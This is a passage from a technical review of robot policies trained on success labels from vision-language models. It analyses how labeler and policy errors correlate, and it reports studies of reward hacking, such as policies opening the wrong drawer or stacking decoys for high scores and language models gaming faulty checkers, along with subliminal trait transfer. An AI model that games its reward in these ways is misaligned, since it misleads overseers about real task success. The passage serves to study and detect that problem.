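These estimates could be off by a few points because the published figures are rounded. They suggest that Gemini and the two Qwen models lean toward "success". Gemma-4-31B seems to lean the other way, although most of the reasoning behind the general claim came from it. It may still favor "success" on the unclear cases the researchers read, but reject many clear successes for other reasons.

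A labeler's errors can also differ between data sources. RoboReward seems to reject most successes overall, but it accepted all 30 scripted failures in one kitchen set. Its false-accept rate across all of FailBench would have badly misled a team about that kitchen.

### A family effect among labelers

These rates are enough to recalculate the error correlation, r, after separating successes from failures. This separation removes most of the effect of answering habits. The five general-purpose models in the table above form two pairs from the same developer and eight pairs from different developers.

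| Pair | Overlap | r, all attempts together | r, successes and failures separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B | 0.27 | 0.23 | About 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B | 0.40 | 0.36 | About 0.32 |
| Eight pairs from different developers | 0.22–0.34 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.18–0.28 |

The two Google models did not stand out before because their opposite tendencies hid some of their overlap. With those tendencies separated out, both related pairs overlap slightly more than any unrelated pair. Two pairs are very little evidence, but the result matches the pattern in the text and image studies.

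Lee and colleagues' benchmark results for each dataset show a clearer pattern by model family. The table below gives the range of average distances from the true score on the 1-to-5 scale for five Gemini models, four GPT-5 series models and two sizes of Qwen3-VL (8B and 30B).

| Dataset | Gemini | GPT-5 series | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley MVP: reaching, pushing, picking | 1.25–1.39 | 0.41–0.85 | 0.47–0.82 |
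| KAIST: moving objects without grasping them | 1.11–1.51 | 0.77–1.06 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Roboturk: flattening laundry, stacking bowls | 0.98–1.31 | 0.51–0.63 | 0.79–0.90 |
| CMU Play Fusion: kitchen and table tasks | 0.63–0.89 | 0.99–1.19 | 1.16–1.34 |

All five Gemini models did worse than all six others on the first three datasets and better on the fourth. The two groups are unusually far apart on these four datasets, and on many of the other 19 their ranges overlap. Still, a team that replaced one Gemini labeler with another would probably keep the same weakness on tasks like those in Berkeley MVP. The figures show which kinds of task a model family does badly on, but not whether its members misjudge the same episodes.

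Fine-tuning can reduce a model's errors on some datasets and increase them on others. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B into RoboReward, the average error on the KAIST dataset fell from 0.76 to 0.40. On Austin VIOLA, a set of household tasks such as making coffee, it rose from 0.70 to 1.20. Turning a VLM into a policy changes the model much more than this, so the policy's weak spots may differ from the VLM's.

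### The case for inheritance

Before robots learned from VLM labels, researchers were already asking whether systems that share components also share failures. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) were concerned about people whom every automated system rejects, for example when several employers use similar hiring software. Their component-sharing hypothesis was that systems with common data or models will fail the same people. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, while sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how developers had adapted it to each task.

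For a labeler and a policy, the argument for inheritance is strongest at the vision encoder. Let E be the encoder, x₁ an image of a held cup and x₂ an image of a gripper closed just beside the cup. If

E(x₁) = E(x₂),

then f(E(x₁)) = f(E(x₂)) for any function f that comes after the encoder, whether f produces a verdict or a movement. In practice the encoder's two outputs will rarely be identical, but if they differ by less than the ordinary variation between images, the effect is much the same.

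Detail can also be lost before an image reaches any network. Zhang and colleagues trained all their policies on 224 × 224 pixel images. If such an image shows 80 centimeters of table, each pixel covers about 3.6 millimeters, so a 5-millimeter gap beside a cup is less than a pixel and a half wide. A labeler that receives the same image will have trouble resolving that gap, whatever its backbone.

The argument applies only to what a single image contains. A later frame might show the cup still on the table, a second camera might show the gap, and the gripper's position sensor might show that the jaws closed further than a cup would allow. A policy that uses any of these can be right where a labeler with the same encoder is wrong. The argument also assumes that both models have the same encoder, but action training often changes the policy's encoder.

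### Information that is encoded but unused

A policy is less certain to inherit a labeler's failure if the labeler's network contains the right information but fails to use it. Veikherman and colleagues asked the two VLMs discussed earlier about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs. They translated each image patch's internal representation into a ranking of words and checked whether the correct word, such as "red", ranked above the alternatives. Allowing for mistakes by the test, they estimate that the right information was present in at least 77.5% of one model's errors and 61% of the other's.

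They then strengthened each model's attention to the relevant object. This corrected 25% of the errors where their test had found the evidence and 12% of the errors where it had not. Changing how a model processed information therefore let it use some of what had gone unused. Action training could have the same effect. For example, a policy could learn to react to a gap that the labeler's text output does not reflect.

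Results of this kind are easy to overstate. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) tested three VLMs on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68% to 91% of their errors, at least one middle layer had favored the correct answer. But this happened almost every time a model wrongly answered "no", and less than 5% of the time when it wrongly answered "yes". Middle layers that favored "yes" regardless of the picture would produce the same pattern, so much of the apparent knowledge could be a bias toward "yes".

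Zhang also replaced the internal state behind a wrong answer with the state from another question. This almost never corrected the answer, so Zhang concluded that the middle-layer signal does not drive the output. The test was weak because there was little reason to expect a correction. There were only two possible answers, and the replacement always came from a question whose correct answer was the same as the model's wrong answer.

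*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the model behind many robot labelers, on questions that require facts about something pictured. Each model made both kinds of error, sometimes failing to recognize the subject and sometimes recognizing it but still answering wrongly. These studies all used still images and fairly large subjects. It is still unknown whether VLMs usually encode a narrow gap beside a gripper but don't use it, or never encode it. The same methods could address this.

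### What action training changes

Policies tend to perform best when action training changes the vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues turned VLMs into policies with the encoder either frozen or trainable, then tested them in SimplerEnv, which simulates a real robot's tasks. Freezing the encoder cut the success rate from 47% to 26% for a policy built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 55% to 13% for one built from PaliGemma.

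A follow-up experiment suggests that the original visual features lacked something needed for control. The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict robot actions from real images, then froze its encoder while turning the model into a policy. The policy succeeded 46% of the time if the encoder had been updated in the first step and 28% if it had been frozen there too, about the same as with no first step.

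By contrast, many labelers, including RoboReward and RoboJev, keep the public encoder unchanged. A labeler and a policy that both started from Qwen3-VL may therefore process the same image differently by the time they are used together, and the policy may detect details that the labeler misses. The success rates do not show whether the new features help with contact, since better estimates of the gripper's position could equally explain them.

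The choice of backbone affects which tasks a policy fails, but so do the training and modules added to it. In the same simulator, Zhang and colleagues' policies from six Qwen models each failed all 24 attempts at stacking cubes, while a policy from the small model Kosmos-2 succeeded in 29% of attempts. The backbone alone cannot account for these failures, because ThinkAct, a policy that another team built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, succeeded in 9%. Two policies from the original PaliGemma succeeded in 4% and 25%, depending on the module that produced the movements.

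Training on actions also erases abilities. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared the policy OpenVLA with the VLM it came from. OpenVLA had to choose among several boards with pictures on them and put a carrot on the one that matched the instruction, while the VLM answered questions about the same scenes.

| Kind of picture | Original VLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
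| Color | 69% | 69% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Weather symbol | 62% | 32% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% |

Color probably survived because robot instructions often mention it. The comparison may exaggerate the losses, since placing a carrot requires more than answering a question, although the researchers put the carrot where the policy could reliably grasp it. Another of their tests suggests that much of the visual information remains. A simple classifier using the policy's visual features recognized the subject of a photograph 80% of the time before further training on robot tasks and 77% after.

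To fix this, they kept the policy's internal features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model during training, which improved success in most unfamiliar scenes. That vision model is also another source that the policy would have in common with any labeler that uses it.

Forgetting during action training can weaken the correlation between a policy's errors and its labeler's while making shared errors more common. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Both are then wrong in 2.8% of cases. If action training removes the correlation but raises the policy's error rate to 30%, both are wrong in 3% of cases.

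The labeler and the policy can also err in the same direction for unrelated reasons. A policy trained almost entirely on successful demonstrations tends to carry on after a failure, as described earlier, and a labeler may tend to answer "success". If the policy carries on after 80% of failed grasps and the labeler accepts 36% of failures, as estimated for Gemini 3 Flash, both will be wrong on about 29% of failed grasps even if their errors are independent. Changing the labeler's model family would help only if the new labeler accepted fewer failures.

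### What robot experiments have varied

A direct test of inheritance would vary both the policy's backbone and the labeler's, as in the crossed design described earlier. The closest robot experiments each varied only one. Lee and colleagues trained the same policy with rewards from two VLMs and from a person, but the policy was unrelated to either VLM. Zhang and colleagues compared policies built on nine VLM backbones, but the simulator determined success, so there was no labeler whose errors the policies could share. Neither experiment can show whether a labeler accepts more failures from a policy in its own family.

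FailBench includes attempts by several known policies, but its accuracy scores don't establish whether labelers share errors with policies built on related models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking outperformed both of the top Google labelers on only one source, SimplerEnv, where Google developed all three policies. That would fit shared errors, but two of the three policies are versions of RT-1, an older policy that did not start from a VLM, and the attempts are simulated, which could affect labelers differently. ArmnetBench shows the opposite pattern, since Google's Gemma-4-31B was the most accurate labeler there even though the policy, π0.5, also has a Google backbone, PaliGemma. Balanced accuracy also combines false accepts with false rejects, whereas inherited errors should appear as extra false accepts on failures that the policy itself did not notice. To look for those, a team would need to know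 what each policy did after its mistake as well as how the attempt ended.

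## What training does with errors the policy shares with its labels

Suppose a robot attempts household tasks 1,000 times. Of these attempts, 700 succeed, 200 fail visibly, and 100 are unnoticed failures, in which the policy carries on as if it had succeeded. The labeler accepts 630 of the successes and 45 of the failures, so 93.3% of the 675 accepted episodes are real successes, and many teams would be happy to train on them.

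The effect of training depends on which failures the labeler accepts. If its errors are unrelated to the policy's, it accepts 15% of each kind, or 30 visible failures and 15 unnoticed ones. If the errors are related, the 45 accepted failures might be 40 unnoticed ones and 5 visible ones. The labeler's accuracy and overall false-accept rate are the same in both cases.

### One round of training

Filtered imitation trains the policy only on accepted episodes. For simplicity, the table below assumes that the new policy produces each outcome as often as it occurs among those episodes.

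| Outcome per 1,000 attempts | Before training | After, unrelated errors | After, related errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 700 | 933 | 933 |
| Visible failure | 200 | 44 | 7 |
| Unnoticed failure | 100 | 22 | 59 |

Training removes many failures, and the success rate rises by the same amount whether the errors are related or unrelated. But 89% of the remaining failures go unnoticed when the errors are related, compared with a third when they are unrelated. A second round of training with the same acceptance rates would leave 28 failures per 1,000 attempts with related errors and 12 with unrelated ones.

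A filter can't change how often the robot meets each object. Suppose that the 100 unnoticed failures all occurred in 120 attempts with glass cups, and that the other 20 attempts succeeded. The accepted cup episodes then contain 18 successes, plus 15 failures if the errors are unrelated or 40 if they are related. After imitating these episodes, the policy would succeed in 55% of cup attempts if the errors are unrelated but only 31% if they are related. Its success rate over all objects would be about 90% with unrelated errors and 91% with related errors, because the labeler with related errors rejected more of the failures with other objects.

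Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected episodes. A common method subtracts the average reward from each episode's reward, which here is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The average is 0.675 whether or not the errors are related. Successes receive an average reward of 0.9, so training favors them with a strength of 0.9 − 0.675 = 0.225. For unnoticed failures, the figure is 0.15 − 0.675 = −0.525 with unrelated errors and 0.4 − 0.675 = −0.275 with related ones. Training still discourages unnoticed failures when errors are related, but only about half as strongly.

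These averages assume that each acceptance is random. The labeler might instead accept every unnoticed failure of one recognizable kind, such as the 40 in which the jaws line up with the cup in the main camera's view. Each of those would earn the full reward of 1, more than the 0.9 that a real success earns on average. Training would then make that kind of failure more common.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

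*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) draws the same distinction between random and systematic errors. A random error is independent of the task and the model's output once the true result is known, so the model can't make it more frequent. A systematic error depends on some property of the task or the output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a systematic false accept exploitable if the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

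Egashira and colleagues trained small language models to add and subtract long decimals, a task with exact answers, and inserted errors into the program that checked the results. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers had a similar effect, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

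Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to the right one, by about the fiftieth training step nearly every wrong answer passed, so almost all attempts earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also leveled off too low. When the accepted word was "python", the models learned to write code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

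The outcomes depended mostly on how often the model produced the rewarded behavior before training and whether that behavior tended to accompany correct answers. Common behaviors led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare behaviors that went with wrong answers faded away.

The policy already makes any error it shares with its labels, so training can reinforce the error without the policy first having to discover it by chance. If the misleading feature usually accompanies success, performance is more likely to plateau than collapse. For example, a gripper's jaws line up with the cup in most real grasps as well as in some failed ones.

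A lower error rate can even lead to a worse result. In another test, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up less accurate than when it accepted both, probably because the rewards pushed them in one direction. A camera that can't show the gripper closing behind a cup might affect a robot the same way, since it would hide misses on only one side.

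These results come from small language models with artificial errors, so the speed and size of the effects may not carry over to robots. But the distinction between errors that a policy can influence and those it can't doesn't depend on the task.

### Why related errors are easier to learn

The policy's features also determine how easily it learns a labeler's mistakes. The relevant theory comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable student model learns from a weaker teacher's labels and often becomes more accurate than the teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this improvement to differences between the features the two models use.

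Their example is recognizing the make of a car. A teacher might rely on the shape of the body and a student on the logo. The teacher's mistakes follow certain body shapes but are unrelated to the logo, so to the student they look like random noise and average out over many cars. If the student relied on body shape too, it could learn the teacher's mistakes.

A labeler might label a grasp by whether the jaws line up with the object. Its errors would then show no pattern that a policy could learn from how far the jaws have closed, but a policy that relies on alignment, as the labeler does, could reproduce them precisely.

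Dong and colleagues derive a formula for the case where both models fit simple linear functions to fixed features. Let t be the number of independent feature directions that the teacher uses, s the number that the student uses, k the overlap between them, and N the number of labels that the student receives. The part of each model's error that comes from noise is

teacher: C × t

student: C × [k + (s/N)(t − k)],

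where C depends on how noisy the teacher's own training examples were and how many it had. More labels shrink only the second term in the brackets. The student keeps the error in the overlapping directions however much data it receives.

One of their simulations used t = 200 and s = 100. The formula then gives these values for the student's error as a share of the teacher's:

| Overlap | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
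|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 14.5% | 6% |
| k = 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% |

Using ten times as many labels cuts the student's error by more than half when the features barely overlap, and by about a tenth when they overlap heavily. The simulations matched the formula. In a test on real photographs, the image model CLIP learned to estimate people's ages using labels from five ResNets, and its gains were again closely related to the overlap.

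The theory covers noise in the examples from which the teacher learned its task. It treats a blind spot left over from pretraining as bias, a different kind of error, and gives only an upper limit for it. The formula also assumes that both models' features are almost sufficient for the task, so it does not cover a gap beside the cup that neither network represents.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They had four small models label the training data for three larger ones on 15 language tasks. Before training, the larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy and the labelers averaged 79.2%. After training on the small models' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% when trained on correct labels.

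Students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the labeler's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since students can learn more from a labeler that is far more accurate than they are. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was a modest −0.35. The experiment did not vary similarity alone, so it can't establish that similarity caused the difference in gains.

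On test questions where the labeler was wrong but a student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the labeler's answers was still right 71.9% of the time, so students did not simply copy their labelers. Students also reverted to their original tendencies more often on new questions than on the training questions. This helps when the original tendency was right, but it preserves a shared error, because the labels and the policy's original tendencies both lead to the same mistake.

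### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared weights might transmit more than label errors. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love cats, had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal. The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same or closely matched weights.

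Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on the rank. In one experiment, the original Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a copy of itself that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 but only 9.1% at rank 4. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening prompt that had accompanied the training data. Updating all the model's weights instead of using LoRA made the effect disappear.

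Nobody appears to have published a test of subliminal learning on robot policies. A verdict of success or failure seems a poor way to transmit traits, since it carries at most one bit per episode, while each three-digit number can carry about ten. Instructions and captions written by a VLM carry far more, so using LoRA to train a policy on text from its own base model would be closer to the conditions of these experiments. For now, this possibility is a reason to record where training text comes from, though it isn't evidence of a problem.

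### Policies that exploit a VLM's reward

There is much more evidence that a policy can learn to earn a VLM's reward without doing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The VLM often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward kept rising, but the robot never completed the task.

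Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, measured this gap on 40 tasks, mostly in simulation. Their policies started with random movements, and their only reward was a VLM's estimate of progress. They compared perceived success, the highest progress the VLM reported, with true success, the highest reward under the task's real criterion, on each task. When GPT-5 or the Gemini models supplied the reward, most failures had high perceived success but low true success. The researchers' own labeler, SOLE-R1, built from Qwen3-VL-8B, more often gave failing policies low scores, which left them with too little guidance to improve. It trained policies to at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5.

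The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and assigned each failure to one main error by the labeler:

| Main error | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | SOLE-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 42% | 38% | 9% |
| Counted appearance, such as being near the goal, as progress | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 14% | 17% | 34% |
| Could not tell the object's state from the views | 11% | 13% | 29% |
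| Other | 15% | 12% | 13% |

The samples are small, but they suggest why the general-purpose models were easy to exploit. These models mistook, for example, an object hidden behind the gripper for a lifted one, and a gripper near an object for a grasp. A policy that tries thousands of movements will eventually find ones that produce such views. Training SOLE-R1 on realistic failures seems to have made it harder to exploit, since a version trained without them was exploited more often.

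Exploitation doesn't always stop a robot from improving. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a VLM that scores robot videos. A simulator recorded which drawer really opened.

| Reward during training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
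| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record of the outcome | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A team that checked only the success rate would have approved the Robometer policy. On a physical robot, the same training raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy check. Given one random success and one random failure from the original policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot made little progress, and these were easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, close to chance.

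Luo and colleagues explain the result with a rule about which outcomes grow. Many training methods reward high scores but penalize large changes to the policy. If β is the strength of that penalty, then for small changes

rate of change of log p(c), as 1/β increases = (average score of outcome c) − (average score of all attempts),

where p(c) is how often outcome c occurs. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores above average, even if it scores below a real success. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32.

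During training, an outcome sometimes competes only with certain other outcomes. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, and it chose between them mostly by position. Before training, the researchers compared scores for the two positions and predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. After training, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%, while the rate in the other two fell from 18% to zero.

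By the same rule, a related labeler is most dangerous early in training, when it can reinforce a shared error that it would suppress later. In the opening example, the labeler accepted 40% of unnoticed failures, below its average acceptance rate of 67.5%, so those failures became rarer. Suppose instead that a weaker policy produces 200 successes, 700 visible failures and 100 unnoticed failures. If the labeler accepts the same share of each kind, its average rate falls to about 24%, and 40% is now above average. One round of filtered imitation would raise success from 20% to 76%, but it would also raise unnoticed failures from 10% to 17%. An unrelated labeler that accepted 15% of each kind of failure would reduce unnoticed failures to 5%.

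### Errors found by search and errors present from the start

None of these experiments shows that a shared backbone makes exploitation worse. Schroeder and colleagues' main policies began with random movements, so they had to find the labeler's weaknesses by trial and error. Luo and colleagues used diffusion policies trained for a single task instead of VLAs. Their initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts, and Robometer scored those attempts highly, so the policy and the labeler already had an error in common without sharing a VLM.

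A policy can find a labeler's weakness through search if the policy can vary its behavior and the labeler has a systematic error. Changing the labeler's model family may replace one exploitable error with another. When the policy and labeler share an error from the start, no search is needed, because the policy already makes the mistake and the labeler already accepts it. Sharing a foundation model could make such errors more frequent.

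*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows what can happen to errors that are present from the start. Zhang trained small language models to write short programs and rewarded any program that passed the tests supplied with its task. Each task had only about three tests, so some wrong programs always passed. A comparison group was rewarded using about 100 stricter tests per task. Training lasted 400 steps, with five runs for each kind of reward.

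In the main model, about 15% of the rewarded programs were false accepts, meaning they failed the more demanding tests, and this share barely changed during training. The untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so the weak tests mostly rewarded existing mistakes rather than causing new ones. Programs sampled from the untrained model also predicted which tasks would have the most false accepts, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

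On new tasks, models trained with the weak tests scored on average only 0.2 percentage points lower than the comparison group, although their training scores were 8.4 points higher. The gap was 1.6 points on tasks where the weak tests were known to accept wrong programs, so the harm may have been concentrated there. But Zhang found this difference after seeing the data, and results from the other two model families did not clearly confirm it.

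Training compared several attempts at each task. Right and wrong programs that passed the tests earned the same reward, so when a group of attempts contained both, training favored neither over the other. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so training favored only wrong ones. Even so, Zhang detected no growth in the share of wrong programs that passed. A robot policy that shares an error with its labeler may similarly keep making that error, unnoticed, while the rest of its behavior improves.

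### When training corrects a shared error

Training can still correct a shared error. A policy that varies its movements may grasp the cup properly by chance, and if the labeler accepts real grasps more often than misses, training will favor real grasps. With a success rate of one in six, as in the cup example, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 77%. If the policy succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 8%. Exploration is therefore least useful where the policy almost always makes the mistake, and it can't help if the labeler never distinguishes a miss from a grasp.

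Other parts of the task can supply the missing signal. A labeler that mislabels the grasp may still correctly label the box as empty at the end of the episode, and reinforcement learning can then discourage the whole sequence. Correct labels on other objects may help too. If the labels for metal cups are reliable, the policy may learn from them to center its gripper, and this behavior could carry over to glass cups. Both routes depend on the labeler being right about something useful to the policy, which is probably part of why self-improvement with a shared PaLI backbone worked on real robots.

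Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing their faulty checker with an accurate one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage in the cases that had leveled off, but the collapsing case needed it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the behavior that the faulty checker wrongly rewarded but learned to combine it with correct answers. A robot might similarly keep lining up its jaws in the main camera's view while also learning to close them on the cup.

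### Signs during training

A policy's search for a weakness in its labeler usually leaves a trend in the data, but an error the two share from the start may leave none. Based on these experiments and the worked example, a team would expect the patterns below.

| What to track | Policy finds a weakness during training | Error shared from the start |
|---|---|---|
| False accepts among accepted episodes | Start low and rise | Present in the first batch; may stay flat or fall |
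| Labeler's success rate compared with the true rate | Gap widens | May show no gap overall, only on certain objects |
| Accepted failures | Converge on a few behaviors or camera views | Resemble the original policy's failures |
| Retries after a missed grasp | May fall | May be rare from the beginning |

The first three rows require the true outcome for at least a sample of episodes. Two warning signs can be seen without it. The labeler may start accepting nearly every attempt at a task, which leaves little difference in reward to learn from. Visible failures may also disappear much faster than a person watching the robot would expect from its progress. Both can also happen when a policy has mastered a task, so they are reasons to check the outcomes but don't prove a problem.

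Sorting failures by kind is more informative than tracking only the success rate. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, successes and wrong-drawer failures rose together, and only separate counts revealed the problem. A steady retry rate is reassuring only if the number of missed grasps is also known, because a miss that the policy doesn't detect won't trigger a retry.

In the cup example, the labels alone would not show that the true success rates differ after one round of filtered imitation. Both labelers would accept 90% of the successes with cups, but the unrelated labeler would accept 15% of the failures and the related labeler would accept 40%. Both would report a success rate of 56%, while the true rate would be 55% with the unrelated labeler and 31% with the related one.

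## Choosing a labeler that fails on different cases

A labeler exposes a policy's unnoticed failures only when it correctly judges cases that the policy gets wrong. A team can look for such a labeler in several ways, but each removes only some causes of shared error.

| Change | Cause it removes | Cause it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force, touch, sound or weight | Shared visual features; cameras that can't show the outcome | Faults in sensors that the policy also uses; different outcomes that feel or sound alike | Hardware, and often a detector for each task |
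| Instrumented fixture | The same, for the condition it measures | Everything it doesn't measure | A fixture for each task |
| More cameras or later frames | An outcome hidden from one view or moment | Shared ways of interpreting images | Cameras and longer inputs |
| Crop of the decisive region | Distraction from the rest of the scene | Same model, same cameras | A second model call |
| Different model family | Shared weights and one developer's methods | Overlapping data, hard images, same cameras | Often some accuracy |
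| Different pretraining | Shared pretraining data and objectives | Common robot data, same cameras | Few strong models to choose from |
| Several labelers voting | Mistakes that only one labeler makes | Mistakes that most of them make | Several model calls |

### Force, touch and sound

S. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *A Coordinated Dual-Arm Framework for Delicate Snap-Fit Assemblies*, compared sensors for detecting the moment when a part such as a pen cap or USB plug snaps into place. They recorded about 500 insertions and trained the same type of small network on each signal. In the table, precision is the share of reported snaps that were real, recall is the share of real snaps the network detected, and F1 combines the two.

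| Signal | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Force along the direction of insertion | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Joint effort | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Accelerometer on the gripper | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Contact microphone | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Touch pads in the fingers | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The best signal came from the arm's own joints and needed no extra hardware, although high friction or heavy gearing can hide it on other robots. The researchers cut the recordings by hand around each snap, and the same networks were unreliable on a continuous stream. A labeler would have to find the right moment itself, and it would need a camera or other evidence to tell whether the part had snapped into the correct socket.

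Force can be ambiguous too. According to the review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a peg meets a large resisting force when it reaches the end of its hole, and even imprecise force readings are often good enough to guide an insertion. But *CoTacWAM* (2026) warns that a plug jammed against the panel can produce as much resistance as one that is properly seated. Its failure detector therefore uses the history of force and motion to judge whether the insertion is making progress. *CoTacWAM* trains this detector separately from the policy, but both depend on the robot's touch sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead both.

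Sound provides the clearest evidence that adding a weak signal can help. Inceoglu, Aksoy and Sariel (2023), in *Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures*, trained networks to detect failures in 324 recordings of a robot pushing, placing, pouring and stacking. Sound was the least accurate input, with an F1 of 0.66 on its own, but adding it to color and depth images raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.87. The size of the gain suggests that many of the errors made with sound were on different recordings from those made with images.

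The test was small, though. Every recall figure is a multiple of 1/37, so adding sound may have corrected as few as four recordings. An earlier version of the system (Inceoglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2020, *FINO-Net*) reached 98.6% accuracy on 229 recordings, which suggests that such results depend heavily on the dataset. Sound also caused errors, as when two containers knocked together during a successful placement and the network with sound reported a failure.

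Touch can also supply a progress score. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang et al., 2026) trained a reward model on maps of how the robot's finger pads deform, with no camera input. As a simulated robot assembled gears, a camera-based model's reward stopped rising once the gripper reached the part, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was complete. The camera-based model also became much worse at separating successes from failures when objects were in new positions, but the touch model did not.

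On a real arm, adding the touch reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%, and at inserting a peg by 10 percentage points. A person still supplied the success labels in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that touch can replace human labels. Each new task also needs its own reward model and demonstrations, which for the real tasks were 40 successes and 40 failures.

Most other evidence comes from policies that use these sensors to act. In *MicCheck* (2025), adding an inexpensive microphone raised success at picking and pouring from 4 to 8 out of 10 attempts, and sound was most reliable when contact made a distinctive, repeatable noise. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) reports higher success with touch than with an additional wrist camera on three contact-rich tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on two of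 them. Replacing the low-cost touch pads changed the baseline readings, so a labeler that uses them would need recalibrating after a replacement.

A team could also pass sensor readings to its VLM labeler. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra as a controller and found that vision and touch together worked better than either alone. Forces written as numbers also seemed to guide the model better than images of the touch sensor's output. But a VLM that receives both camera images and force readings could still misread an image and give it more weight than the force reading. Keeping a separate verdict based only on the sensor gives the team a chance to see when it disagrees with the VLM.

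### Fixtures that register the outcome

When a robot repeats the same task at a fixed station, the workpiece can record the result. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a board for practicing car wiring on which an LED lights up when the robot makes an electrical connection. The boards cost no more than a few hundred dollars each. The task also requires running the cable through particular clips, which the LEDs can't detect, so the routing has to be checked another way. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a robot contest in which circuitry in the task board similarly tracked each completed step.

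Simpler instruments can be enough. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) notes that vacuum pressure in a suction gripper shows how reliable a grasp is when cameras can't. In the running example, the gripper's own position sensor could detect the missed grasp. A scale under the box would show that nothing had arrived if the object is heavy enough to register, but it couldn't distinguish between two objects of similar weight.

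A policy can still learn to exploit an instrument. If the scale's reading is the reward, the policy can earn it by pressing on the box with the gripper. Taking the reading after the arm has moved away prevents this particular exploit.

### More views, later frames and crops

Changing the images is easier than adding sensors, but some recordings don't show the outcome clearly. Chen had one person label 200 publicly shared robot videos, and the outcome was ambiguous in 65 of them, so switching to a different model family would not make those 65 labels reliable.

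Another camera can supply the missing view, but the labeler has to use it, and the VLM in the grape example did not. A team could ask the labeler about each view separately and reject the episode if any clear view contradicts the others, although FailBench did not test this.

Later frames can also help, but they work best alongside earlier ones. On unfamiliar robot setups, Chen's labeler had a 77.6% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure when it saw only the final frame. That chance was 89.0% when it saw ten frames and the final view from any other camera.

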